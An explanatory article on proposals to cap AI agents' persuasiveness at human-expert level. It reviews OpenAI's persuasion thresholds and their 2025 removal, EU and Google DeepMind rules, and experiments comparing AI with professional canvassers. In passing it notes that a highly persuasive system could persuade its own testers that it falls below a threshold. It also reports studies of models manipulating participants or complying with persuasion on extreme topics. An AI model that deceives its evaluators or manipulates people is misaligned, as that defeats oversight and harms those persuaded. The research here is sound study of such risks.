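# Capping the persuasive power of AI agents at the level of human experts

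## What a cap at human-expert strength is, and who has tried one

A cap at human-expert strength is a proposed limit on AI agents that try to change people's minds. An agent could argue, sell, raise money or campaign for whoever it works for, but no more effectively than a skilled human would in its place. The idea responds to a worry, in print since at least 2021, that AI systems could become far more persuasive than people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came nearest to adopting a cap. From December 2023 to April 2025, its safety policy barred it from releasing models above a stated level of persuasive ability, but that level described typical human persuaders rather than experts. Nobody appears to have published an expert cap that specifies the experts, the test and the limit.

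Suppose a landlord has an AI agent handle lease renewals. The agent writes to a tenant to propose an 8% rent increase, answers her objections and writes again two days later. She did not hire the agent and cannot change its instructions. The landlord is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. The tenant is a *listener*, someone the agent is trying to persuade who is not its principal. Lapsed donors contacted by a charity's agent and voters texted by a campaign's agent are also listeners.

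*Persuasion* means intentionally changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them, whether by good reasons or bad ones. Some writers leave out the intention. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, because a chatbot can convince people of things its makers never wanted them to believe. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who, after repeated conversations with the company's LaMDA model, came to believe it was sentient. Intent is hardly in question with the landlord's agent, since the landlord supplies the aim. But Lemoine was using LaMDA himself, whereas the tenant is dealing with an agent that someone else is using, and that difference matters for the cap.

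*Manipulation* is a narrower term, meaning influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. The agent manipulates the tenant if it invents a rival applicant for the flat, but not if it persuades her by truthfully pointing out that similar flats nearby cost more.

Rules about persuasion usually restrict methods. They forbid a letting agent from inventing a rival applicant but allow an accurate comparison, however well it works. A cap on strength restricts results. Suppose a thousand tenants hear from an AI agent and a thousand similar tenants hear from an experienced human letting agent. If 60% of the first group sign and 45% of the second, the AI exceeds a strict cap by 15 percentage points, even if everything it wrote was true. An AI that lied but got only 20% to sign would be under the cap, though it would break any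 reasonable rule on methods.

The two kinds of rule are not fully independent, because some rules on methods rest on an assumption about how well the method works when humans use it. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, ignores "puffery" such as a claim to sell the best product ever, presumably because customers see through it. Burtell and Woodside point out that customers might take the same boast much more seriously from a personal assistant they trusted.

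### The rule and its four blanks

Written out, the cap has this form:

> An AI agent acting for a principal may not move listeners on [outcome] by more than [margin] above what [a stated group of human experts] achieve in [stated situations].

The bracketed terms determine what the cap requires, and one of them is the group of humans used for comparison. A rule-maker could compare the landlord's agent with an average letting-agency employee or with the best negotiator in the city, and those two people may differ more from each other than either does from the machine. The *human baseline* is the chosen group's measured effect under stated conditions.

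The outcome might be a signature, the rent the tenant agrees to, or what she now believes about the local market. An AI agent could match human letting agents on signatures and still get tenants to agree to much higher rents. Any test of persuasion is noisy, so a margin of zero would fail some AI agents by bad luck, while a generous one would let through AI agents plainly stronger than any letting agent. The situations are perhaps the hardest part to specify. A single e-mail is easy to compare, but an AI agent can also answer at three in the morning, for as many weeks as the tenant keeps writing. No letting agent does this, so somebody has to decide what the human equivalent would be.

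A cap at human-expert strength is a *relative cap*, because it rises if the experts get better. An *absolute cap* limits the size of the effect, whatever humans can do. An example is "no more than five extra signatures per hundred tenants."

### Early proposals

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Beth Barnes, 2021) lists several ways to keep persuasive AI from manipulating society. One is to stop such systems from becoming common, and Barnes's advice for doing so is "don't build anything too competent at persuasion". Barnes puts no number on "too competent", but does describe high competence for forecasting purposes. A person is warned that a charismatic AI avatar may be lying and can fake its evidence, then talks to it for as long as they like. The AI is highly competent if, about half the time, the person comes away trusting it above other sources of information for at least the next few days.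 A companion bot is moderately competent if, after some months, it sways someone's opinions as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would.

Barnes treats the most charismatic people, given plenty of time and data about their target, as a lower bound on how persuasive a machine might become. Barnes does not suggest capping machines at that level, or think that danger begins only above human level. Barnes argues that human persuaders are limited mostly by how few hours they have for personal conversation, so AI systems that people talk to a great deal could shift opinion a long way without being superhuman at anything.

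Burtell and Woodside wrote that a successful ban on AI persuasion would avoid every problem they discuss, but would have serious drawbacks because almost anything can persuade. Their example is the Thai government's support for Thai restaurants abroad, which it hopes will make diners think better of Thailand. A ban broad enough to cover every such route would also prohibit a large share of all AI, and a narrower one would have many loopholes. They also considered restricting powerful persuasive systems to a few responsible governments and companies. They doubted that countries would accept one another as responsible, and noted that national rules do little about persuaders operating from abroad. Anyone can also copy a model once its weights, the numbers that make it up, are public or stolen.

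A cap on strength partly avoids the Thai restaurant problem because it leaves persuasion legal, so nobody has to sort all AI systems into persuasive and unpersuasive ones. It does nothing about foreign operators or stolen weights.

Of these early writings, the same paper comes closest to using human persuasiveness as a benchmark. Burtell and Woodside warned that if AI systems became more persuasive than, for instance, 99% of humans, their unregulated spread could seriously degrade discourse between people. They meant the figure to illustrate the danger and did not propose it as a limit. A cap at expert level could allow the persuasiveness they warned about, because a good professional fundraiser may well be more persuasive than 99% of people, and a system that exactly matched that fundraiser would comply.

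### OpenAI's ceiling, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, shared the expectation behind these proposals. He had predicted on Twitter that AI would reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, possibly with "very strange outcomes", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. On 18 December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a policy for tracking catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or kill or severely harm many people. Persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

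OpenAI graded persuasion by the level of human persuasive content a model could turn into a commodity. It reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation on a doorstep or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes a lot of human work. Although the grades measured strength, much of the worry behind them was that a model could produce everything up to its own level at almost no cost.

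| Level | Human yardstick or effect | What OpenAI expected from it | What the policy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact, since such articles are already common | Release |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a chat with a randomly assigned person | Real help to biased journalism, get-out-the-vote drives and ordinary scams | Release |
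| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections | Further development, but no release |
| Critical | Able to get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets | Neither |

The last column follows from two rules. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. A very persuasive model could therefore reach the public if safeguards lowered its score to medium. To find the worst case, OpenAI also tested models without safeguards, using tailored prompts and versions trained for the particular misuse.

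The lower three levels are relative, since each compares the model with something humans produce. "Critical" is closer to an absolute limit because it describes an effect on people without comparing the model with humans.

None of the four levels is set at expert strength. A champion debater is much more persuasive than a randomly assigned conversation partner and much less persuasive than someone who can sway a whole country, and OpenAI gave no rule for classifying a model in between. If a model stayed at medium until it met the description of high, OpenAI could have released one as persuasive as any professional canvasser. If it left medium as soon as it was more persuasive than typical people, the limit was much stricter than an expert cap. The op-ed example adds to the ambiguity, because people who write for reputable newspapers are often professionals.

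The framework also left three of the four blanks mostly empty. OpenAI loosely identified its comparison humans, but it described the outcome only as "persuasive effectiveness", gave no margin, and applied the levels to static and interactive content without specifying a topic, an audience or a length of conversation. It admitted that its thresholds were speculative and promised to refine them. Its ceiling also applied to everything a model might be capable of, whereas the tenant needs a limit on what one agent does to her in one negotiation.

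By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had already risen to medium, the highest level the ceiling allowed it to release, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks*. On 15 April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. In the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI stated that persuasion did not fit these criteria, without specifying which ones it failed. It added that many of the problems needed societal solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI safety researcher, told Axios that the framework existed for catastrophic risks and was "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI".

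OpenAI moved persuasion to other parts of its rules. It barred people from using its products to manipulate political views, restricted their use in political campaigning and lobbying, and investigated misuse such as covert influence operations. These rules limit the purpose and subject of persuasion, so they apply to a campaign's agent however persuasive it is. They do not cover the landlord's agent, so for ordinary commercial persuasion the change removed OpenAI's only limit on strength.

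Reactions were mixed, and Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected several for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion can be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, formerly head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the decision a mistake given that language models were growing more persuasive, and wondered whether revenue was the reason for it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might be downgrading risks just as their systems came closer to posing them. The reported medium scores lend some support to her concern but don't establish a motive.

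A safety researcher outside OpenAI, whom Goldman and Kahn did not name, thought the change was reasonable. The researcher argued that terms of service could deal with malicious uses, and that persuasion was hard to test before release and vaguer than a chemical attack or a cyberattack. The argument about testing is weaker now, because experimenters in 2025 and 2026 measured AI systems against champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations and found the AI more persuasive. The combined effect of such conversations across an electorate is still much harder to test in advance.

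The most detailed objection came from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz had praised the original framework for including persuasion, which other labs' comparable policies lacked. The only technical ground Mowshowitz could find for excluding it was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, a test that fits persuasion poorly. Such a framework may not need to cover harms that people can see and reverse, but people whom a system has persuaded, including those in charge of it, may no longer want to reverse anything. A system at the old critical level could presumably persuade its testers that it was below that level.

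That is a good argument for keeping some limit on persuasive strength, but a weaker one for setting it at the level of human experts. Mowshowitz thought problems would begin well below the critical level, yet people have always lived among skilled salespeople and preachers, and they do change their minds back.

### The rules in 2026

Persuasion has since returned to OpenAI's documents, apparently because the law requires it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet California's and the EU's rules for advanced models, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, with influence operations and election interference as the main examples. The framework sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks and for weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory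 and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A cap would need the kind of measurement that OpenAI has set aside. The framework is also aimed at harms far larger than any that could come from a lease renewal, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or destroys a billion dollars' worth of property.

In Europe, the pressure comes from a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025. The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way for companies that choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers under the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, and must keep adding safeguards until each risk is acceptable. Providers decide what is acceptable as part of their own assessment,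 and in CSET's account that decision involves no comparison with human persuaders.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrections, and fine a model's provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. To enforce a cap on persuasive strength, regulators would first need access to the models.

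In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a manipulation threshold to its own safety policy. Under the April 2026 version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and would likely cause severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and expects to revise it.

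Google DeepMind's threshold differs from an expert cap because it depends on how much harm a model could do, not on how its persuasive skill compares with a human's. A model no better than a human canvasser could cross the threshold if it made canvassing so cheap that the total harm became severe, while a model more persuasive than any human could stay below it if it were used only to sell kitchens. A model that crosses the threshold can still be released after a review in which the company must show that safeguards have brought the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The company may take into account whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public.

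Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a safety assessment of one of its models, confirms that the policy is about outcomes: economic, physical and psychological harm to people, and damage to society such as democratic decline. The company's research also covers methods. Google DeepMind (2026) describes experiments that measure efficacy (whether manipulation succeeds) and propensity (how readily a model resorts to it). The researchers randomly assign participants to an AI condition or a non-AI baseline and compare changes in their attitudes and behaviour. Elon Musk's company xAI also tests for harmful manipulation under its own framework, as its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) records.

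Some limits are built into the models, which refuse to argue for certain things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without being tricked, although Google is the one company of the three with a published manipulation threshold. Such refusals restrict the topics a model will argue for, so a model that refuses to recruit for extremists may still be free to persuade tenants more effectively than any human letting agent.

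The AI Act also contains outright bans that apply to AI agents. In its guidance on agents, the European Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and warns that complying with them may require safeguards in an agent's design. Both bans cover practices reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An agent might well violate them if it invented a rival applicant and frightened the tenant into a lease she could not afford. But an agent that used accurate figures and good timing to persuade nine in ten tenants to accept the higher rent would run little risk of violating them, even if it was far more persuasive than the human letting agent.

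## Measuring how far a conversation moves someone

Setting a cap requires measuring how far the landlord's agent moves tenants and how far human letting agents move them. Experimenters measure this by randomly assigning people to different conversations and comparing what they think or do afterwards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

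### One conversation, step by step

The listener comes from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research, in this case for about £12 an hour. She reads a position on British policy and answers three questions about how far she agrees with it, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The average of her answers is her starting attitude. Software then assigns her at random to an AI persuader, a human persuader or a *control*, which is a chat with ChatGPT-4o on a neutral, non-political topic. Nobody tells her whether her partner is human. She and her partner take turns writing for two to ten rounds, and the typical persuasive conversation lasts six rounds and 14 minutes. Afterwards she answers the same questions.

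Some of the change in her answers would have happened anyway. People reconsider after someone asks them a question. A listener who first answers 98 has little room to go up and may well come down. Fifteen minutes of pleasant chat might also make people more agreeable about everything. Random assignment spreads these influences evenly across the groups, apart from chance differences, so subtracting the control group's change removes them. The remainder is the *persuasive effect*, the average change the conversation caused compared with a control conversation on a neutral topic. Its usual unit is the percentage point (pp), one point on the 0–100 scale.

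The measured effect of a conversation depends on what the control group does. In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the control group read one-sided information cards. The results therefore measure how much more persuasive a conversation is than the cards. An AI system that is only as persuasive as the cards could still change people's views a lot.

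The rules of the chat also affect the human score. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-written text, and they stopped the humans from typing while they waited for a reply. They acknowledge that disabling pasting may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers. A letting agent with a folder of stock replies, for example, might do better at work than in this experiment.

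### From raw ratings to an effect

Suppose nine people rate the statement "City buses should be free". One woman in the AI group answers the three questions with 30, 45 and 36 before the conversation, which averages 37, and with 52, 58 and 49 after it, which averages 53. She has moved 16 points. The invented averages for all nine people are:

| Group | Each listener, before → after | Average before | Average after | Average change |
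|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 40→43, 55→54, 61→65 | 52 | 54 | +2 |
| Human persuader | 35→46, 58→64, 60→70 | 51 | 60 | +9 |
| AI persuader | 37→53, 50→66, 66→79 | 51 | 66 | +15 |

Nobody in the first group discussed buses, yet their ratings rose by 2 pp. Subtracting those 2 pp leaves a persuasive effect of 7 pp for the human and 13 pp for the AI, a difference of 6 pp.

With nine people this would be mostly luck. Hackenburg and colleagues aimed for about 1,000 conversations with each group of human persuaders, and they estimated the effects with a regression, which makes the same comparison while allowing for other things that influence the second rating. In their attitude experiments it has this form:

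> second rating = constant + *b* × first rating + issue + *c* × attempt + **group** + persuader + listener + error

The *group* term is the one a cap would use. The neutral chat serves as zero, so the value for the AI group is the AI's persuasive effect, and subtracting the value for the humans gives the AI's lead. The other terms make that comparison fairer or more precise:

- *First rating* allows for where people started. In the bus example the control group began one point higher than the others, so comparing only the second ratings would put the AI's effect at 12 pp. Plain subtraction gives 13 because it assumes that a one-point head start carries over in full. The regression estimates *b* from the data, and if *b* were 0.8 the effect would be 12.8.
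- *Issue* gives each of the ten policies its own level, so that a persuader gains nothing from drawing an easy topic.
- *Attempt* counts the listener's earlier conversations, since many people came back for several sessions and may have grown tired or wary.
- *Persuader* and *listener* allow for people who are consistently better at persuading or consistently give higher ratings. Without the persuader term, the 975 conversations that 19 canvassers held in one experiment would count as 975 separate pieces of evidence about canvassers, when much of what they reveal is about those 19 people.
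- *Error* is whatever the rest cannot account for.

People who are asked the same questions twice may try to look consistent, which could distort the results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, tested this by repeating six published experiments on 13,163 Americans, asking some of them before and after and others only after. Asking twice made the measured effects slightly smaller, but it reduced the noise so much that they recommend it for most purposes. They cite an earlier estimate that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's answers spread) takes about 1,000 people if researchers ask only afterwards, and between 200 and 600 if they ask twice.

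### One AI lead, several sizes

In the third experiment, the human persuaders were professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm who had held a median of roughly 10,000 conversations in their careers. They moved attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by 5.9 points more, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 4.3 to 7.5. AI also beat every other group of humans in the attitude experiments.

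The fourth experiment measured donations. Listeners talked about Save the Children with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each listener could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus and AI raised them by 21.3, a difference of 14.7 points, or about 15 pence per listener. The researchers had no donation from before the conversation to include in the regression, so they adjusted for listeners' prior support for the charity, stated willingness to give, age and politics.

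AI's advantages on donations and attitudes are not directly comparable, even though the figure for donations is two and a half times as large. Both are in percentage points, but these represent pence for donations and steps on an agreement scale for attitudes. The experiments also used different models and instructions. For donations, the researchers used only Claude Opus 4.6, their most consistently persuasive model, and told it to explain what a donation achieves. For attitudes, they used several models and told them to provide information about the policy.

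Even for donations, the size of AI's lead depends on whether a rule-maker counts donors or money. The share of people who gave anything was only 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to AI than after talking to a canvasser. Most of AI's advantage came from larger gifts. Among people who donated, those who had talked to AI gave 12.9 percentage points more of their bonus. A cap based on the number of donors would therefore show less than half the lead that a cap based on the amount given would.

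Attitude change can also be measured either by how far people move or by how many change sides. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, had a chatbot argue openly with Americans about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. One conversation moved the average attitude by about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12% of the scale's length. When they treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote, the shift was 21 percentage points. Presumably many people started near the middle, so a small change in attitude was enough to switch their vote. In the British attitude experiments, 48% of listeners who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

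The delay between the conversation and the measurement makes the largest difference to the result. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again. In the attitude studies, 2,782 people, about two-thirds of the original number, rated the policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead was now 1.5 pp (0.5 to 2.4). Listeners from the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Those who had talked to AI gave 1.4 pp more than those who had talked to a canvasser (−2.2 to 5.0), which was not a detectable difference. The team had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

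### Differences and ratios

A cap could limit how many points the AI may lead by, or how many times the human effect it may reach. Dividing the AI's effect by the humans' gives a quite different picture of the same results:

| Outcome | AI effect | Human effect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude just after, against canvassers | 12.8 pp | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 1.9 |
| Share of £1 donated just after, against canvassers | 21.3 pp | 6.6 pp | 14.7 pp | 3.2 |
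| Attitude just after, listeners who came back, against all humans | 12.9 pp | 7.3 pp | 5.6 pp | 1.8 |
| The same attitudes 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 pp | 0.4 pp | 1.5 pp | 4.8 |

By the follow-up months later, AI's lead had shrunk by almost three-quarters when measured as a difference but had more than doubled when measured as a ratio. Suppose one law barred AI agents from exceeding canvassers by more than 5 pp, and another barred them from being more than twice as effective. The 5 pp limit would rule out the AI based on immediate attitudes but allow it based on later ones, while the ratio limit would do the reverse. Both would rule it out based on donations. These comparisons use the central estimates and, at the follow-up, substitute the wider group of human persuaders for canvassers.

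Ratios are useful because they have no unit, so a rule-maker can compare an effect measured in pence with one measured in points of agreement. But they become erratic when the human effect is small, and they are undefined when it is zero, as the true human effect after several months may have been. Even the donation ratio is imprecise. The neutral group in that study had only 341 people, so the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 percentage points. With AI's effect held at 21.3 points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.8 to 14.

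The ratio of the AI's effect to the human's also depends on the control group, but the difference between the effects does not. In the bus example, the AI moved its listeners 15 points and the human moved theirs 9, so the difference is 6 points with any control group. The neutral chat moved the control group 2 points, which makes the effects 13 and 7 and the ratio 1.9. If the control group had instead read a leaflet that moved them 5 points, the effects would be 10 and 4 and the ratio 2.5. A law that limited the ratio would therefore have to specify what the control group does.

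Many researchers report *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either a human or an older OpenAI model that knew some personal details about them. In debates that were not ties, the model was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The researchers also reported this as an 81.2% increase in the odds, because 64.4 to 35.6 is about 1.81 to 1, or 81% better than even. A rule that only banned agents from being "50% more persuasive" than a human would let whoever measured persuasiveness choose the calculation that gave the lower figure.

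### When attitudes and actions come apart

Asking people what they think is easier than arranging for them to do something. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether measuring opinions can stand in for measuring actions. They involved 14,779 British adults and no human persuaders. AI models tried to get people to sign a real petition, for example to protect trees or change the voting system. To count as signing, people had to enter their name and e-mail address on a separate website and agree to receive updates. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

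The researchers then compared versions of the persuader, using 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second, such as stirring up emotion or helping the listener plan when and how to act. How much a version increased support for a petition was only weakly related to how many signatures it collected. The correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 none, was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second. In the first experiment, telling the models to supply information about the issue increased support almost three times as much as other instructions did (0.20 against 0.07 SD), but had about the same effect on signing. In the second, the information strategy was among the best of the eight for attitudes and the worst for signatures, at 16.2 pp. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies reached 23.7 pp.

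Hackenburg and colleagues explain the petition results using a distinction from research on election campaigns, between persuading people who disagree and mobilising people who already agree. Attitudes shifted mainly among listeners who had not supported the petition beforehand, while most of the effect on signing came from existing supporters. Someone who already wants to protect trees has little room to become more supportive, but may not have signed a petition yet.

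The near-zero correlations are weaker evidence than they look. They were calculated across versions of an AI, not across people, so they don't show that a listener's change of mind has no bearing on whether she signs. The samples were also small. By the usual approximation, the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first experiment, which had fifteen versions, and from about −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, which had eight strategies. All eight strategies collected signatures fairly well, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that attitude scores reliably predict which AI agent will get people to act.

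The Google DeepMind experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, found another kind of mismatch, in which the AI changed people's beliefs but not always their actions. On public policy, the AI was better than the information cards at changing beliefs and at getting people to say they would sign a petition, but not at getting them to donate. In an investment task, it changed beliefs and got more people to stake their bonus, but did not get more of them to ask for a financial adviser. On food supplements, a model told to use manipulative tactics changed more beliefs than the cards did, but had no detectable effect on either of the actions measured.

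### Doubts about the numbers

Listeners may be telling researchers what they want to hear. The purpose of such a conversation is easy to guess, and people rated the chatbot far more likely to be trying to persuade them after the open argument about basic income than after a chat about autumn. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) tested how much the wish to please can distort results by deliberately hinting at the answer the researchers hoped for. Over 11 standard tasks, its bounds on the distortion averaged 0.13 SD. The open argument about basic income moved people by 0.36 SD, so a distortion of that size would account for about a third of the effect.

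Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, told some of their 12,000 participants what the researchers were looking for, and the treatment effects did not change. Gaurav Sood suggested in *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, that the participants may not have been paying attention. If so, the result offers little reassurance about persuasion experiments, in which people spend a quarter of an hour on a single topic and researchers exclude those who don't engage. But de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the newer evidence and concluded that demand effects are a limited problem and that good design normally deals with them.

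Hackenburg and colleagues reply that politeness can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. That is a fair defence of the 1.9 pp that lasted, but politeness could still explain some of the 11 pp that faded. A better defence of the comparison with humans is that listeners have much the same reason to be polite in both conversations. If politeness accounted for 2 pp of each effect, AI's lead over the canvassers on attitudes would still be 5.9 pp, though the ratio of the two effects would rise from 1.9 to 2.2.

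People who sign up for paid conversations may also differ from people who receive an unwanted message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage held in listeners' first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. But they concede that people who would never volunteer may respond differently, and that it is hard to get 14 minutes of sustained attention without paying for it.

To measure how much the setting matters, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. Four in ten users in the secret group never encountered the subject. Fading may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers measured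 the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, the secret effect was 0.099 SD, although that comparison was not randomised.

The chatbot in that experiment had to wait for an opening, whereas the landlord's agent writes to the tenant about her rent and she more or less has to answer. This doubt matters more for charities and campaigns, because a lapsed donor can delete the charity's message. Suppose one person in ten replies, whether the sender is a human or an AI, and those who reply respond as the paid volunteers did. A lead of 5.9 percentage points among people who talk then becomes 0.6 points among everyone contacted, while the ratio stays at 1.9. Anyone setting a cap in percentage points would therefore have to specify whether it applies to the people who reply or to everyone contacted.

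The stakes were also small. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, a critique for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that the donations were fractions of a pound and may reveal little about ordinary giving. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that £1 is a low stake and that results might differ for votes, large gifts or regular donations. Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the median human and the median professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and swaying whole publics.

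In at least one study, AI was less persuasive than humans when the action cost people real money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined phone calls to people who had fallen behind on consumer loans, and found AI callers much less effective than human ones at getting them to pay. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid less than those called only by humans. These were older systems, and they spoke rather than wrote, so the result is a poor guide to what a 2026 model could do in a text conversation. But it gives rule-makers a reason not to assume that an AI that is better than humans at changing opinions, or at getting people to part with small sums, is also better when people have real money to lose.

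### Which outcome a law could use

Immediate attitudes are the most practical basis for a legal limit. A tester can measure them on any subject in under an hour, with ratings before and after the conversation to reduce noise. They are sometimes the only outcome available, since an agent that lobbies the public about a planning law may have no goal beyond changing its listeners' opinions. But an agent could pass the test and still be very good at getting people to act. In the petition experiments, the strategy with the smallest effect on support moved it by only 0.02 SD, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16 percentage points.

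Actions are closer to what principals pay for and to the harms that laws such as the EU's ban on manipulation already address. A court can also check whether someone signed or paid. But each kind of action needs its own test, because signing a petition is not much like signing a lease. Researchers also can't ethically let people come to serious harm in an experiment, so any test before release would have to use small sums in place of large ones.

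Attitudes months after a conversation matter most when the decision is also months away, as with a campaign that starts in spring for an autumn election. But they have serious drawbacks as the basis of a general cap. The test takes so long that the company may have replaced the model before the results arrive, and the human baseline is so close to zero that the ratio of the AI's effect to it is meaningless. The test also would not protect the tenant, because a lease she signs while persuaded binds her for the year, even if she changes her mind within a month.

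When an agent's goal is to get someone to do something, whether they do it is therefore a better measure than their attitudes. Attitudes can be used for agents meant only to change opinions. It also helps to measure how much people give or agree to. The donation study used the share of their bonus that people donated, which combines whether they gave with how much. For the landlord's agent, the equivalent would be the average rent increase that tenants accept, counting a refusal as zero.

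## Choosing the human experts to compare with

After choosing an outcome to measure, such as the rent increase that tenants accept, a rule-maker needs a human figure to compare with the AI's. Early experiments mostly took that figure from ordinary people recruited online, who had little reason to try hard. Salvi and colleagues, for example, had such people debate GPT-4 and paid them nothing extra for winning. GPT-4's lead over them shrank when it had no personal details about its opponent.

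Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid their human persuaders for results. People taking a ten-question quiz chatted with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, which argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and 10.3 when it argued for a wrong one, though its influence faded over the quiz and the humans' did not. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found practically no average difference between models and humans (0.02 standard deviations). Neither the debates nor the quiz used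 humans chosen for their skill, so neither result can supply an expert baseline.

### Five groups of human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues tested five groups on the same ten British policies. The effects below are changes in attitude compared with a neutral chat.

| Group | How the researchers chose them | Pay | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | Representative sample of UK Prolific workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 pp |
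| 19 professional canvassers | Recruited from a UK fundraising firm | £140 an hour, prizes | Issues a week ahead | 6.9 pp |
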